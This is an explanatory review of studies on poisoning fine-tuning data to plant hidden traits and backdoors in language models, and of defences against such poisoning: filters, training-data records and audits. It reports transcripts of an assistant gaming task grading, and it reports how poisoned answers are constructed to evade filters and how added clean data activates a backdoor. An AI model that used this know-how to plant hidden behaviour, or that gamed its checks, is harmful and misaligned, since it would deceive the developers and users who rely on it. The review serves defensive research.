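Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. For example, a model told to love owls writes lists of random-looking numbers, and a second model trained on the lists comes to favour owls too. The effect requires both models to start from the same base model, and few real training sets consist of number lists.

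Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted the effect to ordinary instructions and unrelated models. They told a "teacher" model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to give brief answers to the prompts in Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 examples. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the subject, or in which a language-model judge detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers, such as one describing an API as "A software intermediary," looked like training data for brevity.

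The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the chosen subject as its favourite after training on answers from Gemma-3, a model from a different company. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random 10% removed | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
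| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| judge that knows the attack and the subject | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| classifier trained on the same kinds of poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |
| every answer paraphrased | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |

Even the fully informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. For this model, paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four subjects, though Draganov and colleagues describe its benefit as marginal.

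The results for the spectral filters are weaker evidence than they appear, because every example in these training sets was poisoned, which left no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The attack may also need a large share of the data. In tests with smaller sets, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the percentage mattered more than the count. An attacker with 1% of a dataset might achieve little this way. The spectral filters still need to be tested on data with a clean majority and enough poison for the attack to work.

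Later work suggests that the poison does leave a trace. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) presents GradDiff, a method that identifies the hidden trait in the *Phantom Transfer* data without a prior description of it. The testbed included clean versions of the poisoned datasets, which a real defender may not have. Identifying the trait would warn a developer about the dataset, but picking out individual poisoned examples is a different task.

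### Harmless content in an unusual pattern

In other attacks, the text is readable and contains nothing harmful for a content filter to find. The poisoned answers in *The 'Sure' Trap* are a single word of agreement. After fine-tuning, small Llama models complied with harmful requests that were not in the training data when the trigger was present. GPT-3.5 usually gave the one-word answer and stopped, so the danger depends on the model as well as the data.

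This poison is hard to see in the answers alone but not in the whole dataset, where the same word recurs dozens of times, each time after a request that the original model refused. In the idealised round cloud with 1,000 dimensions, a spectral filter would detect four identical answers among 10,000. Real datasets contain many harmless one-word answers, which would make detection harder.

An attacker could leave even less evidence by using a general property of the prompt, such as its length, as the trigger. Any large dataset has both long and short prompts, so no prompt would look strange by itself. The poison would be in the relation between length and answer across many examples, and a filter that ignores that relation would miss it.

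An attacker may not need to write any poisoned examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* used a new score to pick the 100 most unusual examples from a harmless dataset. Models fine-tuned on these examples alone produced much more harmful content. Common defences failed, but the examples were chosen for being outliers, so a defender who computed the same score could probably find them.

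### Clean data can activate the poison

The effect of a poisoned example can depend on the rest of the training set. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that had almost no effect alone but created a backdoor once they added clean data. Their full paper, *Homeopathic Learning*, describes several experiments, including one on misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what people want from the model.

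The poison in that experiment was a set of transcripts in which an assistant games the grading of small tasks. Each transcript came with an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions in the hope that the model will connect the cheating with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary instruction to be helpful.

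Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on sets of 970 examples with different shares of poisoned data. They then asked it general questions and had another language model judge the answers. Under the cheating instruction, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Training on 970 poisoned examples raised this rate to 6.7%, but training on 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples raised it to 15.7%. Under the ordinary instruction, the model trained on the mixed set gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. The figures for the trained models are averages of three runs, each measured at the point in training when misalignment under the cheating instruction was highest, so they may overstate what a developer would see at the end of training.

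The effect was larger in an experiment based on subliminal learning. A teacher model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this effect.

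The clean data has to resemble the poison. In the misalignment experiment, replacing the clean examples with general instructions from Alpaca lowered the rate from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with math problems lowered it to 6.0%.

### Why contrast helps the attacker

In the poisoned examples, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model can learn to associate the trait with either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it tends to learn the association with the task, because the task makes up most of each example and a small adjustment is enough to link it to the trait. Ordinary conversations don't contain the task, so the trait doesn't appear in them. Clean examples of the same task lack the trait, which makes the trigger a better predictor of it.

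They express this as a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger occurs in conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With 5,000 poisoned examples and their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

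| clean examples | same task (q = 1) | unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The first column resembles the German experiment, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match does not confirm the explanation. The formula also can't explain why one model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

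These results are a problem for any filter that scores a dataset in isolation. A developer might test a supplier's data by training a model on it alone. In the misalignment experiment, this would raise the misalignment rate only from 4.3% to 6.7%, so the developer might accept the data and mix it with similar examples from elsewhere. The harm can depend on what the developer adds later, which a score calculated from the supplier's data alone cannot take into account.

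A filter that runs on the final mixture has more evidence, because the trigger appears in every poisoned example and in no clean one. But an instruction shared by a fifth of the data may look like an ordinary template. Another option is to remove or standardise such markers before mixing data from different sources. Removing the names from the German experiment eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested, but Clarke and colleagues left testing removal as a defence to future work.

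No one knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. The experiments used a small classifier of handwritten digits and two language models with at most eight billion parameters, with poisoned data that the researchers had constructed. They did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

### Filters alongside records and audits

A filter can be useful without catching every attack. Draganov and colleagues also tried their simpler defences on an older backdoor with a made-up trigger word. Comparing word frequencies with those in a normal dataset caught every poisoned example and removed no clean ones. An attacker who expects this check has to use a subtler attack, and *Phantom Transfer* requires much more control over the training data than inserting a few strange sentences does.

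Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes combining filters with a tamper-proof record of all training data and an audit of the finished model's behaviour and internal workings. The note mainly concerns attackers who want a powerful model to secretly serve their interests, including employees of the company that trains it. A filter can't stop an insider from adding data after it has run. The tamper-proof record is meant to prevent this, and the saved data can guide the audit. The author suspects that leading companies currently rely on audits, without such records or reliable protection against someone swapping the deployed model, and expects that audits without data records will eventually prove insufficient.

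The evidence on audits is mixed. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with the ordinary *Phantom Transfer* poison, a judge noticed something wrong in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questioning worked much less well on a version in which mentions of Ronald Reagan trigger enthusiasm for Catholicism. The dilution experiment shows a similar limitation, because the model looked normal under the ordinary instruction. An instruction that resembled the trigger without mentioning cheating revealed part of the problem. With that instruction, between 9.5% and 10.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 5.0% for the original model.

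Audits are more limited when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one to anyone without a secret key. Checking that the trainer followed the prescribed procedure would not be enough, because the backdoor can hide in the random choices made during training. An attacker who only supplies data does not control those choices.

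Forethought's note is a research proposal without experiments, and the audit results above do not show how much poison the three measures would catch together. The closest evidence comes from searches that start with a known failure. CodeTracer started from harmful code a model had produced, and Wallace and colleagues started from a misclassified sentence containing the trigger phrase. Both searches found most of the poison, but they require saved training data and someone who has already noticed the attack.
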